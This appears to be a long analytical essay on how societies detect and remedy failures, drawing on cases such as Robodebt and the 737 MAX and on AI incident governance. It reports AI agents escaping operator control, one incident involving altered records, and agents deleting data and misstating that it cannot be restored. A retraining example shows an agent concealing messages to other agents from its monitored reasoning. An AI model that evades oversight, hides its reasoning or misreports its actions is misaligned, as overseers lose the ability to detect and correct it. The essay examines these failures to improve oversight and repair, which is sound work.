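Many people with a complaint never take it to anyone who could compel a remedy. *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1981) draws on a January 1980 telephone survey of about 1,000 randomly selected households in each of five US federal court districts. Interviewers asked about problems in the previous three years, mostly ones worth at least $1,000. A grievance was a belief that somebody else owed the household something. The grievance became a claim when the household asked for what it believed it was owed, and a dispute when the other party refused or resisted.

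| Per 1,000 grievances | All types | Accidents and injuries | Discrimination | After a divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Lawyer used | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filings | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Of every 1,000 grievances, 718 became claims and only 50 led to a court filing. The other party met 269 of the claims without a dispute, and many disputes ended in an agreement. About 32 per cent of claims, or 230, produced no agreement. Together with the 282 grievances that never became claims, that makes about 510 in 1,000 that brought nothing, more than half of them because nobody made a claim.

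People with discrimination grievances did much worse. Of 1,000 such grievances, 706 led to no claim, and 58 per cent of the claims failed, so about 880 brought nothing. Miller and Sarat cite a review that found many cheap agencies with the power to help in the same districts. They suggest that people refused a job would often rather look for another, and that those who complain may become known as troublemakers. After an accident, by contrast, insurers had routine procedures for paying, and lawyers would work for a share of the winnings.

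A claimant normally starts with the party at fault, which often has the power to correct the failure but is not independent. A court has both power and independence, but it can act only if somebody files a case and presents the facts. It may still affect disputes it never hears, because people consider what a judge would decide when they settle.

The five districts were not a random sample of the country, and nobody checked whether the grievances were justified. The survey also began with people who already blamed someone, so it missed everyone who dropped out during the stages that Felstiner and colleagues call naming and blaming.

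### Lysenko's critics

In the Soviet Union, the people with the power to correct a false theory of biology were promoting it. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and claimed that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. Several geneticists challenged him at a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy in August 1948. On the last day, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Officials then dismissed his critics from universities and institutes and closed genetics laboratories. Iosif Rapoport, who had attacked Lysenko at the meeting and refused to recant, lost his post and his party membership.

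Lysenko's critics had the facts and independence, and Rapoport was remarkably willing to oppose him, but they lacked the recognised power to act. When they were dismissed, they also lost the laboratories and students they needed to produce more evidence. Lysenko kept his position until his protector, Nikita Khrushchev, lost power in October 1964. The Academy of Sciences then sent a commission to examine the records of Lysenko's experimental farm, which did not support his claims about cattle breeding. He lost the directorship of the Institute of Genetics in 1965.

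### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare case

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, spread welfare recipients' annual earnings evenly over the year and claimed back supposed overpayments. The scheme was unlawful and produced false debts for people with irregular earnings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

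*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) counts 431 tribunal decisions that questioned income averaging and about 114 that accepted it. But the tribunal could cancel only the debt under review. An appeal might have led to a court ruling on the whole practice, but the department never appealed. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and nobody told the department's head about them.

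InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the department avoided a Federal Court ruling in 2019 by dropping a A$40,000 debt that Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne woman, had challenged. The court found the scheme unlawful late that year, and the government ended it in 2020, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

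In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials reclaimed families' whole allowances over small errors. The Council of State, the highest general administrative court, had binding power and upheld this practice until October 2019. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the agency had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

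### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018. Faulty sensor data had triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond. FlightGlobal reports that on 3 December the FAA completed an analysis that forecast up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the flaw. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

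Steve Dickson, who later headed the FAA, said the agency had thought the directive was sufficient, according to Aerospace America. The forecast covered 4,800 aircraft over about 45 years. By rough arithmetic, it implied only about a 1 per cent chance that one of the roughly 350 aircraft then flying would crash in the next 14 weeks.

But the analysis assumed that 99 of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds, as AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020). The FAA therefore had the power to act but did not know about this important test result. It may also have been unwilling to act, since its head of safety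 still called the first crash a "one off" in February 2019.

### Who can compel an AI developer to change

AI developers have the most authority over their own models. They hold the logs and can stop a run within minutes. But they are not independent, because a pause delays their work and reduces their sales, while outsiders bear much of the harm from a failure.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of withdrawal is much weaker against a model still in training than against one on sale, and many of the incidents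 of 2026 happened during training or tests. It is also unclear how far the Act's duties apply before a company releases a model.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission "without undue delay". It sets no limit in days, although Nolan writes that it allows 15 days, and two for the most severe cases. For these models, the day limits are in the code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show that they comply. The code allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

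OpenAI has signed the code. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from the company about the German wiki but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. It is unclear whether any deadline applied, because thousands of unwanted edits to a nearly dormant website may not count as serious harm. The code also sets deadlines for telling regulators, not victims. If the Medicare break-in counted as a serious breach, OpenAI would have had to tell the Commission within five days of learning of it, but the code would not have set a deadline for telling Australia.

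California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. Neither law gives officials a general power to halt a training run. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the US transparency laws would not have covered events like the wiki incident. California's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, mostly requires death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

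Individual members of Congress can ask questions but cannot compel answers. After the Hugging Face incident, two Democratic representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. A committee could have subpoenaed the same information, but the majority party controls the committees, so Ryan could promise hearings only if the Democrats won the House in November 2026. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had told the EU what it would not tell Congress. If it had, that was probably because only the EU had a law requiring reports.

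| Who | What they can order | How they learn the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Any pause, repair or shutdown | Its own logs and staff |
| European Commission | Documents, evaluations, safety measures, withdrawal from the EU market | Mandatory reports and its own evaluations |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Financial penalties, through the courts | Mandatory reports of narrowly defined incidents |
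| US federal agencies, under their October 2026 practices | Nothing | Voluntary reports |

### The federal practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. Their document's title uses the term "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order told federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".

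The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. According to the National Law Review, they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

Several practices concern authority inside the company. Under these practices, developers should start or resume a run only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk, shut down affected runs automatically, and pause similar agents. Before restarting, developers should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. OpenAI would probably have failed that check when it resumed its tests on 7 July, because it had repaired only the damaged server.

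The practices give nobody outside the company any power. Slides from a NIST workshop in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. The October practices name the bodies, but a developer that has met its existing legal duties may choose whether to tell them anything more. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care. A developer that ignored the practices might then lose a lawsuit, but only after the harm had happened and a victim had sued. Few people harmed by AI will sue if they behave like the households in Miller and Sarat's survey.

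The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they "may also apply" to companies that only use agents. A TechRadar article points out that none of the outside organisations known to have been hit was training or testing an agent at the time. The article's author sells security services to such companies, but the practices do leave a gap. Developers are to notify victims and share timelines with them, but victims get no guidance on what to do next. Developers are to cancel only the credentials they control, so victims have to find and cancel the rest.

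The definition also leaves out actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The agencies treat these as instructed, even though the operator never gave the instruction. They presumably wanted to separate ordinary hacking, which existing guidance covers, from agents that depart from their task. But someone on duty may not know in the first hour whether an attacker is involved, and still has to decide whether to stop the agent.

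### The outside review of OpenAI

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident, and it set the terms. Nolan reports that they had a few days in its offices and could look at roughly the week around the break-in. The terms excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that week.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage was already gone and the investigators had only days to read thousands of pages of logs. Casar told OpenAI he was deeply concerned about the limited scope. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, objected that groups such as METR depend on developers' goodwill for continued access, so they have to consider how hard they can press.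 He wanted dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they needed.

Still, the arrangement had much in its favour. No US law required OpenAI to give anyone access, so the immediate alternative was probably no outside review. The researchers published on 26 August, just over five weeks after OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face, and their findings, such as the altered records, were unflattering to OpenAI. A small team also made sense, because few people have the skills for such work and a larger team might have leaked the passwords and details of security flaws in the logs.

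Aviation investigators also normally involve the company under investigation. When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash, the manufacturer supplies engineers who know the aircraft, but the board leads the inquiry, sets its scope and can compel evidence. The board's influence depends on its access and independence because only the FAA can order a manufacturer to make changes. OpenAI's reviewers had partial access, and their independence was open to question because the company decided what they could see.

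The choice of period also meant that the reviewers could study the agents in detail but not the warnings that OpenAI's staff had received in May and June. The review's findings about the agents may be sound, but it could not show whether the company's managers had acted properly, which was the question where independence from those managers mattered most.

### How widely to share the power to stop

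If the people who know about a problem often lack the power to act, one solution is to let many more people stop the system. Toyota's factories have long given assembly workers a cord to pull when they see a defect. A team leader comes at once, and the line stops only if the two of them cannot solve the problem in time. The worker who sees the defect can therefore act without first persuading several managers. A short pause is usually a small loss compared with irreversible harm.

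False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose 20 people watch AI training runs and judge them independently. Each has a 30 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous run and a 2 per cent chance of mistaking a safe run for a dangerous one.

| Who can stop a run | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 30% | 2% |
| Any one of the 20 | 99.9% | 33% |
| Any two of the 20 together | 99% | 6% |

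If one run in 100 is dangerous, letting any one person stop a run would cause about 33 needless stops for each justified one. Requiring two people to agree would reduce the needless stops to about six and still catch nearly every dangerous run. The two-person rule would work less well in practice, because colleagues with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. A lone night-shift worker would also have to find somebody to agree.

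Stopping a system can do harm once people depend on it. A hospital that uses an AI system to schedule operations might have to cancel them if that system is stopped. Good detection and attribution make the power to stop more useful because they make narrower stops possible.

Misuse of the power to halt a system is harder to guard against than error. An employee with a grudge could halt an internal rival's project, and an outsider could provoke a shutdown by faking an alarm. Governments can do more damage. In 1948 the Soviet state had the power to close any laboratory in the country, and used it against geneticists whose science was right. A government that could halt any AI system at will might stop a model because it embarrassed a minister, or because a rival company had better connections.

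These objections apply much less to a stop that expires. Two employees might be able to pause a run for 48 hours, and only a senior manager who was not running the project could extend the pause. A regulator might have to justify a longer stop to a court. Such limits would not have prevented anyone from acting on OpenAI's alarm of 27 June, and they would make the power less useful to someone who wanted to close a project for good.

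Another option is to give people the power to force a decision but not to make it. Australia took this approach when it replaced the tribunal that had heard the Robodebt cases. Under the 2024 law, the new tribunal's president must tell ministers about systemic errors, and the tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions. It can also compel a department to attend a hearing. Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal, thinks these rules would have made the tribunal confront the scheme by March 2017, when one member ruled income averaging unlawful. He concedes that the department could still have avoided a ruling by the tribunal's senior panel, presumably by dropping the debt, as it did with Masterton's. But it could no longer have relied on ministers being unaware of the problem.

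## Remedy: keeping the means to fix

When the Australian government ended Robodebt, it still knew who had paid the false debts and had the money to refund them, but it could not give people back the years they had spent worrying. Even people who notice a harm, understand it and have the power to act may be able to repair only part of it.

### Four kinds of remedy

People can respond to a harm in four ways.

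- *Containment* stops the harm from continuing or spreading.
- *Reversal* puts things back as they were.
- *Repair or compensation* makes up for harm that nobody can reverse.
- *Prevention of recurrence* changes the cause so that the harm does not happen again.

A failure can remove detection, attribution, authority or remedy and leave the other three. Four hypothetical faults at a payroll company illustrate this.

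| Fault | What the company can't do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| It pays 5,000 wages twice in one overnight batch | Contain it, because all the money has gone by morning | Recall the extra payments, refund overdraft charges, add a check for duplicates |
| It emails payslips to the wrong people | Reverse it, because people have read them | Stop the remaining emails, compensate the workers, correct the address list |
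| It pays wages a month late and is nearly bankrupt | Compensate workers for their bank charges | Pay the wages, stop further delays, change its schedule |
| Old software that nobody can safely change underpays everyone by a few cents | Prevent it from happening again | Correct each month's payments by hand, refund past losses, apologise |

Each kind of remedy also has its own deadline, so the time limit *T* in the delay formula depends on what people hope to achieve. Nobody could reverse the theft of Hugging Face's code after 11 July 2026, but OpenAI could still stop the agents and change the conditions that had let them out. Compensation can still be worth having decades later.

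Work on a remedy often uncovers more of the problem. An older edition of NIST's guide to cybersecurity incidents notes that responders who are removing malicious software often have to return to detection to see whether other machines are infected. OpenAI had to do this in late July, when it found one more saved version of its model still running.

### When the failure breaks the repair tools

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a self-copying program, or worm, began to spread across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. It infected the same machines repeatedly until some were too overloaded to work. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, writes that programmers at Berkeley worked out how to stop it less than 12 hours after it appeared. They published the instructions on mailing lists and Usenet, a network of discussion groups. But many sites had disconnected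 from the internet to keep the worm out, which slowed the spread of the fix.

MIT's Media Lab stopped exchanging email with the outside world and told its users that this would continue until somebody found a way to kill the worm and to tell everyone about it without email. Andy Sudduth, at Harvard, posted an anonymous warning at 3.34 on Thursday morning, 24 minutes after the lab's notice, with three steps that would stop the worm from spreading. His message had to pass through a computer that was offline for most of the crisis, so it did not reach MIT's main campus computing project until Saturday.

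Disconnecting was still a reasonable choice, because it contained the worm and nobody yet knew whether the worm was destroying files. But sites that disconnected also lost their easiest way of getting a repair. Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* quotes Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program that the worm exploited. He thought losing this channel was why it took longer to get everyone back online. MIT and Berkeley kept their outside connections, so their programmers could exchange what they had learned.

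Facebook accidentally lost its repair tools on 4 October 2021, when a mistaken command disconnected its data centres from one another. Its name servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook, were still working. But the data centres automatically stopped advertising the servers' addresses once they lost contact with the main network, so nobody could reach the servers (Facebook, 2021). Many of the tools its engineers would have used to investigate depended on the same name servers, and the separate emergency network was also down.

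Facebook therefore had to send engineers to the data centres in person, where security against intruders slowed them down. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes found that Facebook was unavailable for more than seven hours. An auditing program should have blocked the command but had a bug. Communications of the ACM reported that Facebook would not say more about the program than it had already published. Facebook could presumably fix the bug, but other companies could not check their own tools for the same one.

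A second route into a system is much less useful if it can fail for the same reason as the main one. Suppose each of two routes fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years, but if both routes depend on a component that fails one day in a thousand, they will fail together about once in three years. The best way to find such a component is to switch off the main route during a drill and try to make a repair through the second.

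On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected every computer that had not yet downloaded it, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million had already crashed. CrowdStrike still had the tools to send a correction, but many of these computers crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download it. Somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file.

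Where the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a recovery key, and some companies had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. Withdrawing the update had contained the failure quickly and completely, but repair still took days. Six days after the update, CrowdStrike said that over 97 per cent of its Windows software was back online.

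CrowdStrike could have limited the crashes to about 85,000 computers by sending the update to 1 per cent of its customers first and waiting an hour. The company has since adopted staged releases for updates of this kind. But security updates are often urgent, and customers remain open to attack while they wait for one.

### When the thing to be fixed has spread beyond reach

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it everywhere at once. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Two days later it reduced the flattery by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users did not need to do anything, because OpenAI had kept the old version and controlled every copy of the new one, but OpenAI could not take back the advice that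 the flattering version had already given them.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model in this way. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the files for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but the provider cannot delete copies on other people's computers.

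The developer can still publish a corrected version, but how much this helps depends on who wants the correction. Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded a model that sometimes gives the wrong dose for children's medicines. The developer releases a corrected version and 98 per cent of them switch, so the harm falls by about 98 per cent. Most of the remaining 1,000 haven't heard about the problem. Now suppose the flaw is that the model helps write convincing fraudulent emails, and 200 of the 50,000 want it for that. All 200 will keep the old version, so the harm hardly falls.

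Adding safeguards to later versions has the same weakness. Anyone with the trained parameters can also remove a model's safeguards, usually with a little further training.

Open release also has advantages for correction. Outsiders can study the model closely, which helps with attribution, and can repair it without waiting for the developer. Users of a hosted model depend on its operator being willing to act. A developer could get some of the benefits of both approaches by running a new model on its own servers for several months before publishing the parameters. It would then find many of the common flaws while it could still withdraw the model, though probably not those that appear only after other people have modified it.

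Recall could also fail for a hosted model if someone copied it elsewhere, or if the model copied itself while acting as an agent. The federal practices of October 2026 call for developers to restrict the ways an agent could keep itself running after a shutdown. According to the National Law Review, the practices single out copying model parameters and running a model where nobody monitors it.

### When people have come to depend on it

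People may be technically able to withdraw something but find that doing so would cause too much harm. Suppose a delivery company lets an AI system plan its drivers' routes. In the first month, two experienced dispatchers can take over, and switching the system off costs $5,000 a day. Three years later, the dispatchers have retired, and switching it off would cost $100,000 a day because most parcels would not arrive. If the company then discovers a flaw that does $20,000 of damage a day, it will leave the system on while it looks for a repair, although it would have switched the system off for the same flaw in the first month.

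OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described it as a friend. They protested in large numbers, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

The August removal was a product decision, not an attempt to stop a harm, so the protest does not show that OpenAI would have reversed the removal of a model with a dangerous fault. In April, users were glad when OpenAI withdrew the flattering update after a few days. But the two episodes suggest that a developer has the most freedom to withdraw a model soon after its release, which is also when it knows least about the model's faults.

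An organisation can limit its dependence by keeping an alternative in use. The delivery company could have its staff plan the routes by hand one day a month. That would cost money and seem wasteful until the company needed it, which is probably why few organisations do it for long.

### Undoing what an agent has done

AI agents make remedy harder because one agent can change many systems in a few minutes, and the person responsible may not know which changes are reversible. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on changes and told him it could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered his data. Replit had the means to fix the failure, but a user who believed the agent would not have used them.

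A few days later, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on a computer, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and destroyed the files one by one while trying to move them. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should not depend on the agent that made the mistake, because whatever misled it the first time may also spoil the repair. He recommends backups that the agent can read but not change, and a log that records each operation before it takes place.

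Going back to a saved copy works well for files and databases on one machine, but much less well once the agent has dealt with the outside world. If an agent orders a printer and its operator then restores the agent to its state before the order, the printer is still on its way, but the agent has no record of it and may order another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several recent papers that found this problem. It notes that a restored agent may word the second request slightly differently, in which case the supplier's computer treats it as a new order.

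The saved copy may also be flawed. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically perfect copy can still contain a document that failed its checks or a plan that is out of date. The office assistant that saved false bank details in March would still have them if its owner restored it to its state in May. A restored agent that remembers nothing of the failed attempt may well repeat it. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent and its files together but lets the agent keep a record of what went wrong.

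When an action's effects have left the machine, the usual remedy is to follow it with another action that cancels it out, such as a refund after a payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs each action an agent takes and, after an error, looks up and runs the cancelling action for each. If it finds none, it assumes that the original action had no side effects. This assumption is dangerous because the action may instead be impossible to undo, such as sending an email that somebody has since read.

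*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents recover from one common fault. An agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $1,200. The service makes the charge, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the payment went through, and if it tries again, the customer may pay twice.

The researchers ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a lost confirmation, to separate agents that could not do the task from agents that could do it but could not recover. Their main experiment had 2,880 pairs of runs, covering 12 tasks and two small open-weight models. The agents completed 84 per cent of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, the paired run with a lost confirmation succeeded only 47 per cent of the time. Agents that simply tried again repeated an action in 53 per cent of runs.

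One precaution is to attach a unique code to each request so that the service can recognise and ignore repeats. This raised the overall recovery rate from 43 to 53 per cent, but with only 12 tasks the true gain could be anywhere from zero to 24 percentage points. Only three of the 12 services could recognise the codes, and with those the agents recovered every time and never repeated an action. Three others were safe for different reasons, for example because a database refused to make the same change twice. The codes made no difference at the remaining six.

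Keeping a log on the agent's side was hardly better than trying again (44 per cent). The log recorded what the agent had asked for but could not show whether the service had done it. In this test, at least, recovery depended mainly on what the service's owner had built beforehand. Commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault, so the gap is not just a weakness of small models. The main experiment measured whether agents avoided doing something twice, which is easier than reversing a harmful action.

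| Method | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a saved copy | Put back a deleted database | The agent has already acted outside the machine, or the copy is faulty |
| Run a cancelling action | Refund a payment | No such action exists, or it fails too |
| Mark each request with a code | Charge a customer only once | The service ignores the code |
| Ask first | Refuse to send a file without approval | Someone has labelled the action wrongly |

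The last method tries to prevent irreversible actions. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes labeling each tool an agent uses with how far its actions can be undone. The paper also considers secrets. If an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger and then deletes the original, restoring the file undoes the deletion but not the disclosure. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, already has a simpler form of these labels, but its specification warns against trusting labels from untrusted sources. An operator who required approval for every irreversible action would also face a great many requests, and people who approve hundreds a day soon stop reading them.

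### Containing an agent

In ordinary computer security, responders often begin by disconnecting the infected machine. This may not be enough for an agent, which could keep acting through the other tools and services it has access to. Participants discussed this problem at a NIST workshop of more than 400 people in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of NIST's report. This was the participants' opinion, not a test result, but it is plausible.

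Suppose an agent that arranges business travel can use a company card, an airline account and the staff calendar. It starts booking flights nobody wants, and an engineer disconnects the server it runs on. The airline's website still carries out the bookings the agent scheduled for next week. If the agent also passed its password to a second agent on another server, the second agent keeps booking. The engineer would do better to cancel the card and the password, which would stop the bookings wherever they came from. The participants likewise wanted to contain an agent through its permissions and cancel its credentials.

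This works only if the company knows the agent's permissions and has not shared them too widely. If the travel agent uses the same airline account as the sales department, cancelling the account also cuts off the sales staff. Giving each agent its own credentials avoids this, but the company then has more credentials to track.

Workshop participants said that companies that buy AI systems may also have to wait for suppliers or cloud providers who control the means of repair. They wanted contracts to specify when a supplier must notify its customers and what evidence it must provide. A contract cannot make a repair possible, but it can save a customer from having to find the right person to contact during an incident.

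### Fixes that nobody finishes

People can also have the means to fix a failure but never carry out the fix. In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) tried to find out where this happens. They divided the work that follows an accident or near miss into four stages with 11 steps in total, from reporting it to checking whether the fix had worked. They asked Dutch safety professionals how well each step worked in their own organisation, and analysed 303 complete replies from seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport.

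| Stage | Share who said it worked well | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the incident | 65% | 65% |
| Planning the fix | 60% | 39% |
| Carrying it out | 51% | 20% |
| Evaluating it | 38% | 8% |

Drupsteen and colleagues multiplied the four shares and concluded that organisations use less than 10 per cent of what they could learn. That figure is probably too low, because the stages seem to be correlated. A single factor explained 70 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of the steps. If the same organisations did well at every stage, all four stages could work well in as many as 38 per cent of organisations. The replies are also opinions from people who often carry out the investigations themselves.

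The order of the stages is more informative than the product. Performance got worse at every stage, and 20 per cent of respondents named evaluation as the worst bottleneck, while 19 per cent named reporting. The chemical industry did better than other industries at most stages, but not significantly better at evaluation.

The researchers also visited three companies to find out why. Most people there were willing to act, but investigations and audits produced so many recommendations that individual ones got lost. Usually nobody had a list of them all, and few companies ranked them because everyone regarded every item as necessary. Fixes went ahead when somebody had time and money for them, which favoured quick fixes over those that dealt with deeper causes. Other parts of the company seldom heard about them. When the companies evaluated a fix, they checked whether someone had carried it out,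 but the researchers found no case in which anyone had checked whether it prevented further incidents.

An unevaluated fix is particularly risky for an AI model because further training may hide a fault instead of removing it. Suppose a developer discovers that an agent has been leaving messages for other agents, and retrains it by penalising every run in which its written reasoning mentions them. The agent may stop leaving messages, or it may only stop mentioning them. The reports would look equally good in both cases, but in the second the developer would have made the fault harder to detect. To find out which had happened, the developer would need a test that played no part in the retraining, such as a count of the messages themselves. The National Law Review reports that, under the October practices, developers should respond to an incident in training with a recovery method that neither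 reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later.

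## What past failures removed

Facebook's engineers lost their repair tools for seven hours, and the British Post Office blamed the wrong cause for twenty years. Classifying these and eight other failures by the same rule makes it easier to see which of the four components tend to be missing together and how people restore them.

### The coding rule

A component counts as *kept* only if someone able to use it had it at the time. Chinese villagers knew in 1959 that they were starving, but they could neither change grain policy nor safely tell anyone who could, so their knowledge does not count as detection. A component is *delayed* if it was missing for up to a year and *lost* if missing for longer. The one-year limit is arbitrary, but any limit between 5 and 15 months would give the same codes.

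The duration runs from when people first needed the component until someone who could use it had it. Authority here means the power and the will to order a change. If someone had both but didn't know the facts, the gap counts under detection or attribution. Remedy requires only the means to stop the harm, because otherwise every failure that killed someone would count as a loss of remedy. A question mark means that a reasonable person could dispute the code.

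| Case | Detection | Attribution | Authority | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | Lost, 2 years | Lost, 2 years | Lost?, 16 months | Kept |
| Vioxx | Lost?, 5 years | Lost, 5 years | Kept | Kept |
| Horizon | Kept? | Lost?, 20 years | Kept | Kept |
| Leaded petrol | Lost?, 42 years | Lost, 50 years | Kept | Kept |
| Lysenko | Kept | Kept | Lost, 16 years | Kept? |
| Robodebt | Kept | Kept | Lost, 4 years | Kept |
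| 737 MAX | Kept | Delayed, 4½ months | Delayed?, 3 months | Kept |
| Morris worm | Kept | Delayed, 12 hours | Kept | Delayed, 2 days |
| Facebook outage | Kept | Delayed?, up to 7 hours | Kept | Delayed, 7 hours |
| CrowdStrike | Kept | Delayed, 78 minutes | Kept | Delayed, 6 days |
| *Ozone layer (success)* | Lost?, 2½ years | Kept? | Lost?, 2 years | Kept |

### Disputable codes

Horizon is the hardest case to classify. The Post Office detected the shortfalls at once but not the real harm, which was that it was ruining innocent people. Fujitsu also had records of the bugs. If its staff were free to disclose them, somebody had the correct attribution all along and withheld it.

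Mao had the power to change course throughout the famine, but he lacked facts and, for more than a year, willingness as well. Peng Dehuai gave him some of the facts in July 1959 and lost his post for it. Willingness was missing from then until November 1960, when the leadership issued an emergency directive that gave peasants back some private plots. By contrast, the US aviation regulator may have been willing to act in December 2018 and lacked only attribution. It might have grounded the 737 MAX that month if Boeing had told it about the failed simulator test.

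Merck had a warning sign about Vioxx in 2000. If that counts as detection, detection was missing for about one year rather than five, but attribution was still missing until 2004. A few public-health experts warned about leaded exhaust fumes as early as 1925, but they had no measurements of harm to the public. Soviet geneticists knew what was wrong with Lysenko's methods and kept telling the Communist Party, most notably in a 1955 letter that about 300 scientists signed. The party could have dropped those methods at any time, so remedy counts as kept, but it could not quickly replace the geneticists it had failed to train. It is also unclear how soon Facebook's engineers knew which command had caused the outage.

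Attribution was missing in six to eight of the ten failures, authority in two to four, detection in one to four, and remedy in three or four, depending on how one settles these disputes.

### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use as refrigerants in the 1920s because they were neither toxic nor flammable, unlike the chemicals they replaced. According to NASA, CFCs that drift above the ozone layer break apart and release chlorine, and one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

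The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974, before anyone had observed damage. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978 and the European Community agreed a voluntary limit on production in 1979 (chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC’s*), but neither step was enough.

**Detection.** In the Antarctic spring of 1982, the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi measured extremely low ozone at Syowa station. He reported this at a conference in 1984, but scientists recognised its full significance only after the British Antarctic Survey published its own measurements in May 1985, according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*. Counting Chubachi's report as detection would shorten the time lost by several months. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* calls the British discovery essentially an accident,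 a by-product of research with another purpose.

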